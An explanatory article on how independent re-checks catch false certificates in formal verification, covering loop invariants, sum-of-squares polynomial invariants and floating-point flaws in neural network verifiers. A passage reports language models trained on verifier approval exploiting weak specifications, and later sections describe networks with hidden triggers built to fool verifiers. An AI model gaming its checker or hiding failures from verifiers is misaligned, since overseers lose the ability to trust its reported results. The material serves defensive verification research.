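# Independent re-checks that catch unsound certificates

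## What a certificate is and how a false one gets accepted

In formal verification, which proves that systems meet a precise specification, a certificate is a mathematical object that lets anyone check a claim without repeating the search that found it. *A Framework for the Verification of Certifying Computations* (2013) uses the greatest common divisor as an example. Suppose a program reports that the greatest common divisor of 252 and 198 is 18. Given only that answer, a user has to trust the program. If the program also returns the numbers 4 and −5, the user can check that 18 divides both inputs and that 4 × 252 − 5 × 198 = 18, regardless of how the program found those numbers. The equation means that any common divisor of 252 and 198 also divides 18, so none can be larger.

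Certificates for software and machines follow the same pattern with harder mathematics. An invariant is a property that holds throughout a program's run. A Lyapunov function, which resembles an energy, shows that a system's chosen resting point is stable. *Safe Control with Learned Certificates* (Dawson, Gao and Fan, 2022) defines it as a function that is zero at the resting point, positive everywhere else, and never increases as the system moves. For a system that obeys dx/dt = −x, the function V(x) = x² qualifies because dV/dt = −2x², which is never positive. A barrier function shows that a system is safe by marking out a region that the system cannot leave. A formal proof is a chain of logical steps in a language that a program can check.

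Finding the certificate is the hard part. Engineers have usually built Lyapunov functions by hand from physical insight, as Abate (2025) notes in *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems*. Neural networks, language models and numerical optimizers now generate candidate certificates of all these kinds, and a separate program accepts or rejects them. Sometimes that program makes an unsound acceptance, meaning that it accepts a certificate that does not establish the claim people take it to establish.

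### From proposal to reliance

The learner produces the certificate, and the verifier is the main tool that accepts or rejects it. *Fossil 2.0* (2023) describes a typical arrangement for dynamical systems. The learner trains a neural network until it meets the required conditions at a finite set of sample points. The verifier then checks the conditions symbolically over the whole continuous region, and either proves that they hold everywhere or returns a point where they fail. The learner adds that point to its samples and resumes training. The user receives a system with a claim such as "stable" or "never enters the unsafe region", and normally never looks at the certificate.

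Language models can also do the learner's job. In *Loop Invariant Generation*, Bharti, Kumar and colleagues (2025) asked three OpenAI reasoning models for invariants and checked their proposals with Z3, a solver that decides whether any values satisfy a logical formula. All three models eventually produced an accepted invariant for each of the 133 programs in a standard benchmark, and O1 needed only one proposal per program.

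### A loop and its invariant

Li, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Guiding LLM-based Loop Invariant Synthesis via Feedback on Local Reasoning Errors*, use a short C program whose core comes to the following steps, with m a positive integer:

```
set a to 0 and j to 1
while j <= m:
    either add 1 to a or subtract 1 from a (unpredictably)
    add 1 to j
claim: -m <= a <= m
```

Each pass moves `a` up or down by one, and the claim in the last line is that `a` lies between −m and m after m passes. This is obvious to a person, but a verifier cannot run the loop for every m and every sequence of ups and downs, so it needs an invariant, here −(j−1) ≤ a ≤ j−1 and 1 ≤ j ≤ m+1. The invariant must meet three conditions.

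1. It is true at the start. With a = 0 and j = 1, the first part reads 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0 and the second 1 ≤ 1 ≤ m+1.
2. Every pass preserves it. Suppose it holds and the loop continues, so j ≤ m. The pass changes `a` by one, which leaves it between −j and j, and then raises j by one. In terms of the new j, `a` again lies between −(j−1) and j−1, and the new j is at most m+1.
3. It is strong enough for the claim. The loop stops when j > m. Since j ≤ m+1, j must equal m+1, and the first part becomes −m ≤ a ≤ m.

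The conditions are P ⇒ I, {I ∧ B} S {I} and I ∧ ¬B ⇒ Q, where P is what holds before the loop, I is the invariant, B is the loop's test, S is its body and Q is the claim. The second condition means that if I and B hold before S runs, I holds afterward. An invariant that meets the first two conditions is called inductive. It holds after any number of passes because it holds before the first one and each pass preserves it.

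ChatGPT's first proposed invariant left out the upper bound j ≤ m+1. The proposal was true on every pass but too weak to prove the claim. For example, m = 1, j = 5, a = 4 satisfies it after the loop's test has failed, but violates the claim. When Li and colleagues told the model only that its invariants were insufficient, it replaced the first part with the claim itself, −m ≤ a ≤ m. This is also true on every pass, but the candidate does not guarantee that a pass preserves it, because from a = m the body can step to m+1. The real loop never has a = m with passes still to go, but the candidate does not rule out that state.

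### Why the verifier carries the trust

Nobody has to trust the learner, because its errors can reach the user only if the verifier misses them. *Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) states explicitly that the procedure's soundness comes from the verifier alone, so the learner can use fast approximate training. The idea goes back at least to *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997), in which Necula had untrusted suppliers ship machine code with a proof of its safety. Tampering with the code or the proof usually makes validation fail, and when validation still succeeds, the altered code is safe too.

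All of this assumes a sound verifier. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A verifier is complete if it declares every true property true, so an incomplete one leaves some true properties uncertified. It is sound if every property it declares true is true. When a verifier is unsound, it accepts some false claims, and the user has no sign that anything is wrong.

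Rejections are also easier to check than acceptances. When Z3 rejects an invariant, it returns concrete values that anyone can substitute by hand. When it accepts one, it returns only "unsat", meaning that no values break the condition, and there is nothing more to inspect unless the solver also outputs a proof. Wrongful acceptances are therefore more likely to go unnoticed than wrongful rejections.

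A learner that retries until something passes is more likely to get a false certificate accepted. Tan (2026) mentions in *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* that Goedel-Prover, a language model for theorem proving, tried up to 25,600 candidate proofs on its hardest problems. If a claim is false, every candidate proof of it is wrong. If a verifier has a 1 in 10,000 chance of accepting each wrong candidate, independently of the others, the chance that it accepts at least one of 25,600 is 1 − 0.9999^25,600, or about 92%. Real verifier errors aren't random and independent, so this number is only an illustration, but a small error rate per certificate can become a large one per claim.

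The trusted base is all the software, hardware and definitions that must be right for an acceptance to be reliable. Appel, Michael and colleagues (2003), in *A Trustworthy Proof Checker*, tried to build the smallest useful trusted base for proof-carrying code. Theirs had fewer than 2,700 lines, while those of Java virtual machines of the period had 50,000 to 200,000. Of those fewer than 2,700 lines, 1,865 defined the logic, the arithmetic, the processor's instructions and the meaning of "safe", and the checking program was separate from these. Making the checking program smaller does not shrink these definitions.

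### Six ways for a false certificate to pass

- Rounding error in the verifier's arithmetic. Ordinary double-precision numbers carry about 16 digits, so 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 can come out as 0, an example from Szász and colleagues. A verifier that needs this quantity to be at most 0 accepts, though the true value is 1.
- A bug in the verifier or checker. The loop's three conditions become three questions to a solver, each asking for values that break one condition. A script that merges them into one question demands values for which the invariant is false (to break the first) and also true (to break the second). No such values exist, so the solver answers "unsat" and the script accepts any invariant whatever.
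- An unproved assumption. In Lean, a proof assistant popular with mathematicians, the word `sorry` stands in for a missing proof, and a finished-looking theorem can rest on a lemma whose only proof is `sorry`.
- Interference with the checking run. A proof script for the proof assistant HOL Light can contain ordinary program code and, as Adams points out in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), that code can overwrite the kernel, the part that alone decides whether a proof is valid, with an impostor that lets the script create any theorem it likes.
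- A mismatch between the model and what actually runs. The argument about the loop treats j as an unbounded integer. With 32-bit integers and m at the maximum of 2,147,483,647, j cannot reach m+1; it typically wraps round to a large negative number, and the invariant fails.
- A wrong statement. A program that always returns the empty list meets a specification of sorting that asks only for output in order.

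Rounding falls into two of these classes. A verifier may round while it analyses an idealised neural network, or the deployed network may round and so compute something different from the idealised one. Szász and colleagues stress that exact arithmetic in the verifier fixes only the first problem.

Bugs in mature tools are common enough to take seriously. According to Adams, nearly all theorem provers, including the four most prominent in mathematics, have been unsound in some past version. Agda, another proof assistant, has a public label for bugs that let a user prove a falsehood, from which anything follows. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* counts 9 open and 74 closed issues under that label.

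### Six re-checks

Exact replay repeats the decisive arithmetic with rational numbers, which avoids rounding error. It suits certificates that reduce a claim to sums. For example, to show that x ≤ 1 and x ≥ 2 cannot both hold, a solver can supply the multipliers 1 and 1. Rewriting x ≥ 2 as −x ≤ −2 and adding it to x ≤ 1 gives 0 ≤ −1, which is false. *Incremental Certificate Learning for Hybrid Neural Network Verification* (2025) uses this type of certificate, called a Farkas certificate, for neural networks. Checking one takes only sparse arithmetic.

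Running a second solver checks the same problem with different code. How much this helps depends on how different the code is, since tools with common authors or source files can fail together.

A small proof checker tests each step of the reasoning that the verifier recorded, without doing any search of its own. In *Proof-Carrying Neuro-Symbolic Code*, Komendantskaya (2025) says the checker should be significantly simpler than the verifier and come with strong guarantees of its own correctness. She considers direct verification of a mature neural network verifier close to infeasible, so the effort goes into checking its output instead.

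An axiom audit lists every unproved assumption that a formal proof depends on, including placeholders such as `sorry`. A person then decides which assumptions are acceptable.

Counterexample replay runs the real program, network or controller on an input that supposedly violates the claim. If no such input is known, it has to be found through an active search, called falsification. The search must use the deployed implementation for its results to apply to the deployed system. A confirmed violation refutes the claim, but the claim may still be false if the search finds none.

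In specification review, reviewers check whether the formal statement means what people take it to mean. Appel and colleagues write that an accurate checker "does no good if it checks the wrong theorem". The work can be slow even for experts. Tan cites an advanced mathematics project in which a team spent a month translating one key statement into Lean.

### Honest mistakes and certificates built to deceive

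How useful a re-check is depends on where the false certificate came from. A producer that aims for a valid certificate can still make mistakes, but they are usually unrelated to the checker's flaws. *Trustworthy Graph Algorithms* (2019) relies on this for a software library whose programs return certificates with their answers. An error there goes unnoticed only if a program produces a wrong output and the checker also misses the invalid certificate. If these two failures were independent and each happened once in a thousand times, an undetected error would occur once in a million.

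That multiplication no longer holds when a certificate is built to deceive, because the producer chose it to get past the checker. Adams therefore tells auditors to assume malicious intent from the outset rather than argue that an innocent error is improbable. Deception weakens some checks more than others. Exact replay is little affected if it runs on separate trusted software, since the arithmetic gives the same result whoever supplied the numbers. An axiom audit will find a forgotten `sorry`, but a hostile script that has replaced the display code can print a clean list. Counterexample replay may miss a hidden trigger in a network if no test activates it. A second solver still helps, though an attacker with copies of both tools can test a forgery against each before submitting it. Specification review is also vulnerable, since HOL Light permits variable names containing spaces and logical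 symbols, which can make one formula look like another on screen.

Learners trained on a verifier's approval fall somewhere between a careless colleague and an adversary. Tan rewarded language models for programs that a verifier accepted and found them exploiting weak specifications instead of writing the intended programs. Nobody had asked for deception, and the verifier did not need to malfunction. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) analyses mathematically when such training raises the verifier's reward while correctness falls. For the choice of re-checks, a learner of this kind is closer to an adversary, because training can find the same weaknesses an attacker would look for. The maintainers of Lean similarly class unreviewed AI-generated proofs as potentially malicious.

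## Polynomial invariants from numerical optimizers, re-checked in exact arithmetic

Polynomial invariants illustrate exact replay well, because the certificate is a table of numbers and most errors come from rounding or from stopping a calculation early. One field that needs these invariants is aircraft control, where a flight computer repeats the same loop throughout a flight. In *Numerical Computations and Proofs from Proof-Assistants to Aerospace Applications*, Roux (2025) considers quadratic and polynomial invariants better suited to such loops than the linear ones that most program analysers infer. The invariant has the form p(x) ≥ 0, where x stands for the program's variables, and a numerical optimizer chooses the coefficients of p. The optimizer also reports whether it found a solution, so without a further check it is both learner and verifier.

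### How a matrix proves a polynomial nonnegative

Suppose a loop starts from any state with q(x) ≥ 0, and one pass takes state x to f(x). Roux (2022), in *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations*, gives two conditions that make p ≥ 0 an invariant:

1. p − σq ≥ 0 everywhere, for some polynomial σ that is itself never negative. Wherever q ≥ 0, this forces p ≥ 0.
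2. p(f(x)) − p(x) ≥ 0 everywhere, so a pass never lowers p. This asks for more than an invariant needs, but it is easier to search for.

Both conditions say that some polynomial is nonnegative everywhere. Exact algorithms can decide whether this is true, but the computation they need rises steeply with the number of variables. The usual shortcut is to write the polynomial as a sum of squares, which cannot be negative. Some nonnegative polynomials cannot be written this way, so the shortcut fails to prove some true claims.

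Take p = 2x⁴ + 2x³y − x²y² + 5y⁴, an example that Roux uses. Let z be the list of monomials (x², y², xy) and write p = zᵀQz with

```
      |  2     t     1     |
Q  =  |  t     5     0     |
      |  1     0   -1-2t   |
```

Every value of t gives the same p, because x² times y² equals xy times xy. If Q is positive semidefinite, meaning that vᵀQv ≥ 0 for every vector v, then p is nonnegative, since z is one such v. With t = 1, the bottom-right entry is −3, so Q is not positive semidefinite. With t = −3 it is, and factoring it gives p = ½(2x² − 3y² + xy)² + ½(y² + 3xy)². Any t from −3 to about −0.77 works. A semidefinite solver searches for such matrices, usually with far more free entries. When the solver looks for an invariant, the coefficients of p are unknowns too.

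### Why eight correct digits prove nothing

For linear problems, the simplex method can stop exactly at a corner of the feasible region, and the resulting multipliers are a Farkas certificate. Semidefinite problems have no equivalent method. According to *A Reflexive Tactic for Polynomial Positivity using Numerical Solvers and Floating-Point Computations* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2017), most solvers start from a positive semidefinite matrix Q that does not match the polynomial p, then shrink the mismatch until it looks small enough, typically around 10⁻⁸.

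The final Q therefore shows that zᵀQz is nonnegative, but zᵀQz is only close to p. For example, (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁸ is negative at x = 1. The matrix for (x − 1)² is positive semidefinite and matches every coefficient of (x − 1)² − 10⁻⁸ to within 10⁻⁸, so a solver with that tolerance can report success even though the polynomial is sometimes negative. Lasserre and Magron (2018), in *In SDP Relaxations, Inaccurate Solvers Do Robust Optimization*, explain some wrong solver results by saying that the solver has in effect replaced the given polynomial with a nearby one.

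Higher precision reduces the error in a numerical optimizer's output but doesn't eliminate it, though it is still useful for exploration. *Conjectures in Real Algebra and Polynomial Optimization through High Precision Semidefinite Programming* (2025) uses a high-precision solver because the standard ones are unreliable on many important instances.

### An invariant that fails

Roux's slides open with this loop:

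```
start anywhere with x1^2 + x2^2 <= 1.5^2
repeat forever:
    x1 = x1 * x2
    x2 = -x1
```

The optimizer returned the invariant p ≥ 0 with

p = 1 + 2.46x1² + 2.46x2² − 5×10⁻⁷x1⁴ − 2.46x1²x2² − 5×10⁻⁷x2⁴.

The two tiny coefficients matter far from the origin. At (2219, 0), they change p from about 12 million to about −9,750. Someone might be tempted to delete them and keep the rest because they look like solver error in coefficients that should be zero.

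The cleaned-up polynomial passes the starting condition because x1²x2² is at most a quarter of (x1² + x2²)², which keeps p at 1 or above inside the disc. But it fails the condition on each pass. At (3, 1), p = 1 + 22.14 + 2.46 − 22.14 = 3.46, so the invariant allows this state. One pass takes it to (3, −3), where p = 1 + 44.28 − 199.26 = −153.98, which violates the invariant. Putting the stray terms back changes that result by less than 0.0001.

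The loop might never reach (3, 1), but it does violate the invariant on an actual run. Three passes from (1.06, 1.06), which lies inside the starting disc, lead to about (−1.594, 1.594), where p ≈ −2.38. After the first pass the two variables have equal magnitude, and every later pass squares that magnitude, so it grows without bound from any start with |x1·x2| > 1. No small correction to the coefficients can make this invariant hold. The stray 5×10⁻⁷ was a sign of the error but did not show how large the error was.

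False invariants have also reached print. Roux shows a degree-6 polynomial with 28 terms that Adjé, Garoche and Magron published in 2015 for a loop with two branches, and plots it to show that it is not inductive. Substitution gives a concrete failure. At (2, −1) the printed polynomial is about 0.73. The loop then applies

x1 = 0.5x1³ + 0.4x2² and x2 = −0.6x1² + 0.3x2²

to the old values, which gives (4.4, −2.1), and there the polynomial is about −49. This refutes the certificate. It does not show that the program, which starts near (1, 0.1), ever reaches (2, −1).

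### Rounding to rationals

One repair turns the solver's output into an exact certificate. For the 3 × 3 example it goes as follows.

1. Round the free entries to simple fractions. If the solver returns t = −1.99999998, take t = −2.
2. Compute the remaining entries from the coefficient equations instead of rounding them separately. The bottom-right entry becomes −1 − 2t = 3, and zᵀQz equals p exactly.
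3. Test Q by elimination in rational arithmetic. The pivots, the numbers left on the diagonal as elimination proceeds, are 2, 3 and 13/6. All are positive, so Q is positive definite (vᵀQv > 0 for every nonzero v) and p is nonnegative.

For an invariant, the decimals in p and σ are first converted to exact fractions, and the checker then treats each condition as a claim about a fixed polynomial. For the false invariant above, p(f(x)) − p(x) is about −2.46 at (1, 0), so no matrix can pass the check.

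The result is easy to verify in a proof assistant, but rounding is guesswork. If the solver had returned t = −3.00000001 and nobody had rounded it to −3, the last pivot would have been slightly negative. Elimination on a large matrix can also produce fractions with enormous numerators and denominators. Magron and Safey El Din make the rounding more systematic in *On Exact Reznick, Hilbert-Artin and Putinar’s Representations*. Their algorithm perturbs the polynomial slightly, decomposes the result at high precision, and compensates exactly for the difference. It works for polynomials that remain sums of squares after any sufficiently small change.

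### Keeping the floating-point numbers

Martin-Dorel and Roux avoid most of the rational arithmetic by bounding the error instead of removing it. Let s be the number of monomials in z. Their check has three steps.

1. Confirm that every monomial of p appears among the products of entries of z.
2. Compute a rigorous bound δ on the difference between the coefficients of p and those of zᵀQz. The solver's own figure won't do, because it comes from ordinary floating-point arithmetic.
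3. Subtract sδ from each diagonal entry of Q and test whether the result is still positive semidefinite.

The third step is enough because p = zᵀ(Q + E)z for some error matrix E whose entries are at most δ in absolute value. Adding E to Q lowers vᵀQv by at most sδ times the squared length of v, and the subtraction already allows for that.

The test itself is a Cholesky decomposition, which tries to write a matrix M as RᵀR and breaks down at the square root of a negative number if M is not positive semidefinite. In floating point it can succeed when it should fail. A theorem by Rump bounds this error: if the decomposition succeeds after a further subtraction of c from the diagonal, M really is positive semidefinite, where

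c = nεT / (1 − 2nε) + 4n(2n + 2 + m)η.

Here n = s + 1, T is the sum of M's diagonal entries, m is the largest of them, and ε = 2⁻⁵³ and η = 2⁻¹⁰⁷⁵ are the relative and absolute rounding errors of double precision. For matrices of up to 1,000 rows with entries around 1, c is at most 10⁻¹⁰, while sδ is around 10⁻⁵, so the solver's inaccuracy matters far more than the checker's rounding. Roux proved the theorem in the proof assistant Coq, now called Rocq, using 5,100 lines for six pages of mathematics.

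In practice this check often rejects good answers, because solvers tend to stop near the edge of the allowed region. In the 3 × 3 example, t = −3 sits exactly on the edge and fails after any subtraction, while t = −2 passes easily. Roux, Voronin and Sankaranarayanan (2017), in *Validating numerical semidefinite programming solvers for polynomial invariants*, describe a remedy called padding. The user estimates δ from the solver's stopping tolerance and requires from the start that Q stay positive semidefinite after the subtraction, which keeps the solver's search away from the edge.

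### Results on loop invariants

Martin-Dorel and Roux built the check into ValidSDP, a Coq tactic (a command that tries to prove a goal automatically). It calls an outside solver, brings z and Q back into Coq, and runs the three steps there. A Coq theorem guarantees that p is nonnegative whenever the check returns "true", so a bug in the solver or in the 7,400 lines of code around it can make the tactic fail but cannot make it accept a false proof.

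The 2017 benchmarks included 18 loop invariant problems from earlier papers, with a limit of 15 minutes each. The tactic proved 7 of them, taking between 11 seconds and 8 minutes each. An unverified OCaml version of the same check proved those 7 and one more. Of the ten that neither version proved, three were false, with counterexamples that the paper describes as easy to find. Two were true, and nobody knew whether the remaining five were.

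*ValidSDP* (Martin-Dorel and Roux, 2023) reports a later run that proved 8 of the 18. It proved the two true invariants that the tactic had missed but failed on one that the tactic had proved before. The 2017 paper had already noted that another solver or some symbolic preprocessing could make those two provable. At least one of the two runs proved ten of the 18, and three are false, so almost a quarter of the settled cases were wrong. Such a small sample reveals little about invariants in general, but it is enough to show that the solver's results can't be trusted without a check. Neither run accepted any of the three false invariants.

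The formal proof made the process 10 to 50 times slower in 2017, mainly because Coq had to imitate floating-point arithmetic in software, at roughly a thousandth of the processor's speed. Newer versions of Coq can use the processor's own arithmetic. Roux's 2025 slides show the tactic proving in 0.46 seconds that a three-variable polynomial with about 80 lines of coefficients is nonnegative. Exact decision procedures do much worse on these problems. In Roux's 2022 comparison, QEPCAD settled only one of the 18 invariants, taking 62 seconds where ValidSDP took 7.5.

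These proofs treat the program's variables as real numbers, so they do not cover rounding inside the running program.

### True claims that the checks reject

The padded check fails on some true claims because it needs room around the solution. The polynomial (x − 1)² reaches zero at x = 1. With z = (1, x), its only matrix has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1), and subtracting any positive amount from the diagonal makes it fail the check. Any polynomial that touches zero fails in the same way if z includes the constant 1, because a positive definite Q would make p strictly positive everywhere. Mathematicians say such a problem has an empty interior. Martin-Dorel and Roux say in their 2023 slides that their method "almost never works" on such problems. This is usually less of an issue for controllers, because engineers design them to tolerate small errors and their invariants tend to hold with some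 margin.

Rounding to rationals can succeed without a margin, since it recovers the matrix for (x − 1)² exactly. In the 2017 benchmarks, a rounding tool by Monniaux and Corbineau took 8 seconds on an inequality that ValidSDP could not prove. But rounding cannot succeed if no rational solution exists. Suppose both of these matrices must be positive semidefinite:

```
| 1   a |        | a   2  |
| a   2 |        | 2   2a |
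```

The left matrix requires a² ≤ 2, and the right matrix requires a ≥ 0 and a² ≥ 2. The only solution is therefore a = √2, although every number in the problem is an integer. Rounding a to 1.41421356 violates the right matrix's condition, and rounding it to 1.41421357 violates the left's.

*Certifying Solutions of Degenerate Semidefinite Programs* (Kolmogorov, Naldi and Zapata, 2024) presents a method for both kinds of problem. The method uses the approximate solution only as a guide to where an exact one lies. One example asks for a positive semidefinite 3 × 3 matrix X with X33 = 0 and 2·X13 + X22 = 1. A zero on the diagonal of such a matrix forces its whole row and column to be zero, so X13 = 0 and X22 = 1. Numerical solvers handle this badly. If X11 = 1 and X33 is 10⁻⁸ instead of 0, X13 can be as large as 10⁻⁴, and X22 can then drop to 0.9998.

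The method first takes the rank of X, which is its number of nonzero eigenvalues, from the approximate solution. In the example the rank is 2. The method then adds equations that force the remaining eigenvalue to be exactly zero, and fixes a few entries at their approximate values, here X11 = 1 and X12 = 0, so that the target solution is isolated. Near the target, the two positive eigenvalues stay positive, so any nearby solution of the equations has no negative eigenvalues, which for a symmetric matrix means it is positive semidefinite.

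An exact algebra program solves the equations and expresses each entry through the roots of a single polynomial, which allows irrational answers. In the example, the polynomial has degree 5, and its root 0 gives X22 = 1 and X23 = 0 exactly. The other four roots give matrices that are either not real or not positive semidefinite. A poor starting approximation can make the method fail, but a wrong matrix cannot pass, because the last step tests the exact solution.

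Kolmogorov and colleagues tested the method on 20 small degenerate problems from the literature and certified 16, each in under 10 seconds. The method failed or ran past the 10-minute limit on the other four. The largest matrix it certified was 5 × 5, whereas the degree-18 conditions in the loop-invariant benchmarks can need matrices of up to 55 × 55.

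## Robustness verdicts refuted by running the network

Like ValidSDP, most neural network verifiers ignore rounding in the system they analyse. Several research groups have looked for inputs on which the network's output, when run, contradicts the verifier's verdict.

A classifier is a network that computes a score for each class and outputs the class with the highest score. A robustness verdict is a claim that no input within a distance ε of a given input x changes the classifier's output. For example, a verifier might certify that a network will still classify an image of a handwritten 7 as a 7 if every pixel, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), changes by up to 0.1. The quantity to check is the margin, the score of x's class minus the highest other score. The network is robust at x if the margin is positive for every input within ε of x.

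Testing alone cannot establish robustness, because a 28 × 28 image with 256 brightness levels has up to 51^784 neighbours within 0.1. A verifier has to reason about all of them at once, and it usually does so for an idealised network that computes without rounding.

### One sum, two answers

A 32-bit floating-point number has 24 significant binary digits, so it can represent every whole number up to 2²⁴ = 16,777,216, but only even numbers from there to 2²⁵. 16,777,217 lies midway between two of these, and the standard rounding rule rounds it down to 16,777,216. Subtracting 2²⁴ then gives 0. A 64-bit number has 53 significant digits, so the same calculation gives 1. The order of the steps also affects the result.

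| Calculation | 32-bit | 64-bit |
|---|---|---|
| (2²⁴ + 1) − 2²⁴ | 0 | 1 |
| (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 | 1 | 1 |

Rounding error alone can make a robustness verdict false. Suppose class A's score is (2²⁴ + s) − 2²⁴, class B's score is always 0.5, and s varies between 1 and 2 as the image changes within the allowed distance. In exact arithmetic, A's score is s, so A always wins and the verdict is "robust". In 32-bit arithmetic, A wins at s = 2, but at s = 1 its score is 0 and the network outputs B.

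Software libraries choose the order of additions for speed. There are 3 ways to add three numbers in pairs and more than 34 million ways to add ten. A neuron that reads a 28 × 28 image adds 784 products. The file a verifier receives normally contains the weights but not the order of additions.

### Dimming an image to the edge of its certificate

In an ordinary network, rounding errors are tiny, so they can change the predicted class only where the margin is almost zero. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, searched for such inputs. Their main target was MIPVerify, which turns the network into an optimization problem and uses the commercial solver Gurobi to find the smallest margin. MIPVerify is a complete verifier, so in theory it can settle every case.

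They trained small networks on MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and ran them with five implementations from PyTorch, a deep learning library. The search had three steps.

1. Dim a certified test image until MIPVerify still certifies it but would reject a version dimmer by less than one part in ten million.
2. Use MIPVerify to find an image within ε whose margin is almost the smallest possible.
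3. Run the real implementation on that image with tiny random changes, keeping any change that lowers the margin, until the class flips or 1,000 rounds pass.

A hit counted only if the two images had valid pixel values and were within ε of each other in both 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Checking the distance takes one subtraction per pixel, so rounding errors don't build up. The table gives the number of hits out of 32 images for each dataset.

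| Implementation | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| CPU, matrix multiplication | 2 | 16 |
| CPU, default | 3 | 12 |
| GPU, matrix multiplication | 1 | 7 |
| GPU, implicit matrix multiplication | 3 | 6 |
| GPU, Winograd | 7 | 25 |

That makes 82 hits in 320 cases. The Winograd method, which rearranges the multiplications to save time, has larger rounding errors than the others and accounts for 32 of the hits. In 18 cases the random changes were unnecessary because the implementation already misclassified the image from step 2.

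Each hit refutes a verdict for one implementation. Another implementation may classify the same image correctly, so Jia and Rinard searched separately for each. The 238 misses do not confirm the verdicts, since some came from solver timeouts. The rate of 82 in 320 is not an estimate of how often MIPVerify is wrong on ordinary images, because Jia and Rinard deliberately dimmed every image to the edge of what MIPVerify would certify.

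An incomplete verifier is partly protected here because it overestimates how much the scores can change. Jia and Rinard tested one, CROWN, which certified 29 of the 32 original MNIST images but none of the dimmed versions. This protection failed when they also designed the network. CROWN certified the network they built, but they found violating inputs for it on all five implementations.

Jia and Rinard reject the fix of verifying at ε = 0.1 and claiming robustness only at 0.09999. It guarantees nothing, because someone who controls the weights can magnify the effect of rounding until it exceeds any fixed allowance.

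### Networks built to hide a failure

In *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier* (2021), Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues showed that an attacker who supplies the network can create a large discrepancy between verification and execution. They added a hidden switch to an MNIST classifier, so that slightly brightening one corner of the image changes the output class. The switch relies on a small signal that remains when the network adds its numbers in one order but is lost when the solver handles them differently.

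MIPVerify reported that 4.38% of test images had a violating neighbour within 0.1, the same figure as for the original classifier, but the true figure was 100%. On a toy version of the switch, MIPVerify gave the wrong answer with each of three solvers at every setting that Zombori and colleagues tried.

Running the network easily exposed the problem. Two standard attack programs, which search for misclassified neighbours of an image, were given no information about the switch. One succeeded on more than 30% of images and the other on more than 90%, while both succeeded on less than 3% with the original classifier. But when Zombori and colleagues made the trigger a more specific pattern of several pixels, both programs' success rates fell back to those on the original classifier. The searches no longer found the violations, although anyone who knew the pattern could still have replayed one.

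In quick trials of other verifiers, Neurify wrongly reported "safe" for all 1,000 images tested, nnenum for 180 of 980, and RefinePoly for 33 of 980. RefinePoly builds on DeepPoly, whose developers describe it as sound for floating-point networks. ReluVal gave the right answer but could only process the toy network.

Zombori and colleagues also found a defence that takes little computation. They change every weight at random by up to one part in a billion. The classifier's accuracy stays the same, but the large numbers in the switch no longer cancel exactly. About half the time, this disables the switch. Otherwise the switch still works, but MIPVerify can detect it, and did so for 98.3% of images in their test. It is safest to approve and deploy the altered network instead of the original. The defence targets this trick, and Zombori and colleagues expect that other tricks exist.

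### Theoretical and practical soundness

In 2025 Szász and colleagues distinguished two kinds of soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds, though computed in floating point, always contain the output that the network would produce in exact arithmetic. It is practically sound if its bounds contain whatever the deployed network outputs, on hardware where the result may vary from run to run.

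They prove that interval analysis, the usual way to achieve theoretical soundness, does not ensure practical soundness. Interval analysis carries a lower and an upper bound through every step, rounding the lower one down and the upper one up. For the sum from the table above, (2²⁴ − 2²⁴) + 1 in 32-bit arithmetic, both bounds are 1, which is correct for the exact network. But a deployed network that adds 1 before subtracting outputs 0, which is outside the bounds. If the verifier had followed that order, it would have bounded the first step by 2²⁴ and 2²⁴ + 2, and the result by 0 and 2, which covers both answers.

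An interval verifier has to know the order of operations or allow for every possible order. Parallel hardware may not use the same order twice. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is much harder to compute, and they know of no state-of-the-art verifier that achieves it. Checking the verifier's proof with a second program would not help if the proof is about the network in exact arithmetic.

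The experiments used networks built to detect features of the deployment environment, such as the order and precision of floating-point operations, and exploit them to mislead a verifier. Several well-known verifiers were tested against these networks, and all were vulnerable.

Such a network can also pass replay. If it fails only when the hardware adds numbers in one particular order, running it on a machine that uses another order will not refute its certificate. Test runs that find no failure are therefore weak evidence about an untested platform.

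### Adding rounding to the certificate

All of these networks were designed to fail, so they don't show how much rounding matters for ordinary ones. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tests both kinds. The certifier uses a Lipschitz constant L, which limits how much the margin can change per unit of distance. It certifies x if the margin at x exceeds Lε. For example, with a margin of 2, L = 5 and ε = 0.3, the margin can drop by at most 1.5, so it stays positive. Murray and two colleagues had previously built a formally verified certifier of this type that works in rational arithmetic, so repeating its calculations in exact arithmetic would reveal no errors.

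It still issued false certificates, because the networks themselves run in floating point. For three ordinarily trained networks running in 32-bit arithmetic, Murray found violations at distances between about 4 × 10⁻⁸ and 2 × 10⁻⁶, which are too small to matter in practice. At the distances normally used for these networks, from 0.141 to 0.3, a search found no other valid images that would refute a test image's certificate.

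Murray then added to each network large constants that cancel in exact arithmetic. The MNIST network's accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%, and the other two networks lost less than two percentage points. The certifier's calculation also stayed almost the same, but the same kind of search now refuted certificates for ordinary test images.

| Network | ε | Certificates refuted | Share of certified images |
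|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.3 | 24 | 0.25% |
| Fashion MNIST | 0.25 | 204 | 2.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.141 | 370 | 7.9% |

The true numbers may be higher, since the search can miss violations. Murray rechecked every reported pair of images in exact arithmetic, separately from the search that found it.

A larger L would not fix this. However close two inputs are, rounding can still move the output by a fixed amount, so no Lipschitz constant describes the running network. Murray keeps the exact network's constant and subtracts two further terms:

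margin at x − Lε − (E₁ + E₂) > 0

E₁ bounds the rounding error in the margin at x, and E₂ bounds it at any input within ε. Both are calculated layer by layer. If D is the error bound after one layer, the bound after the next is αD + β, where α is roughly the most that the next layer can stretch its input and β is the rounding error that layer adds. β grows with the size of the numbers involved, so large constants increase it even when they cancel. A separate condition rules out overflow, where a number becomes too large for the format.

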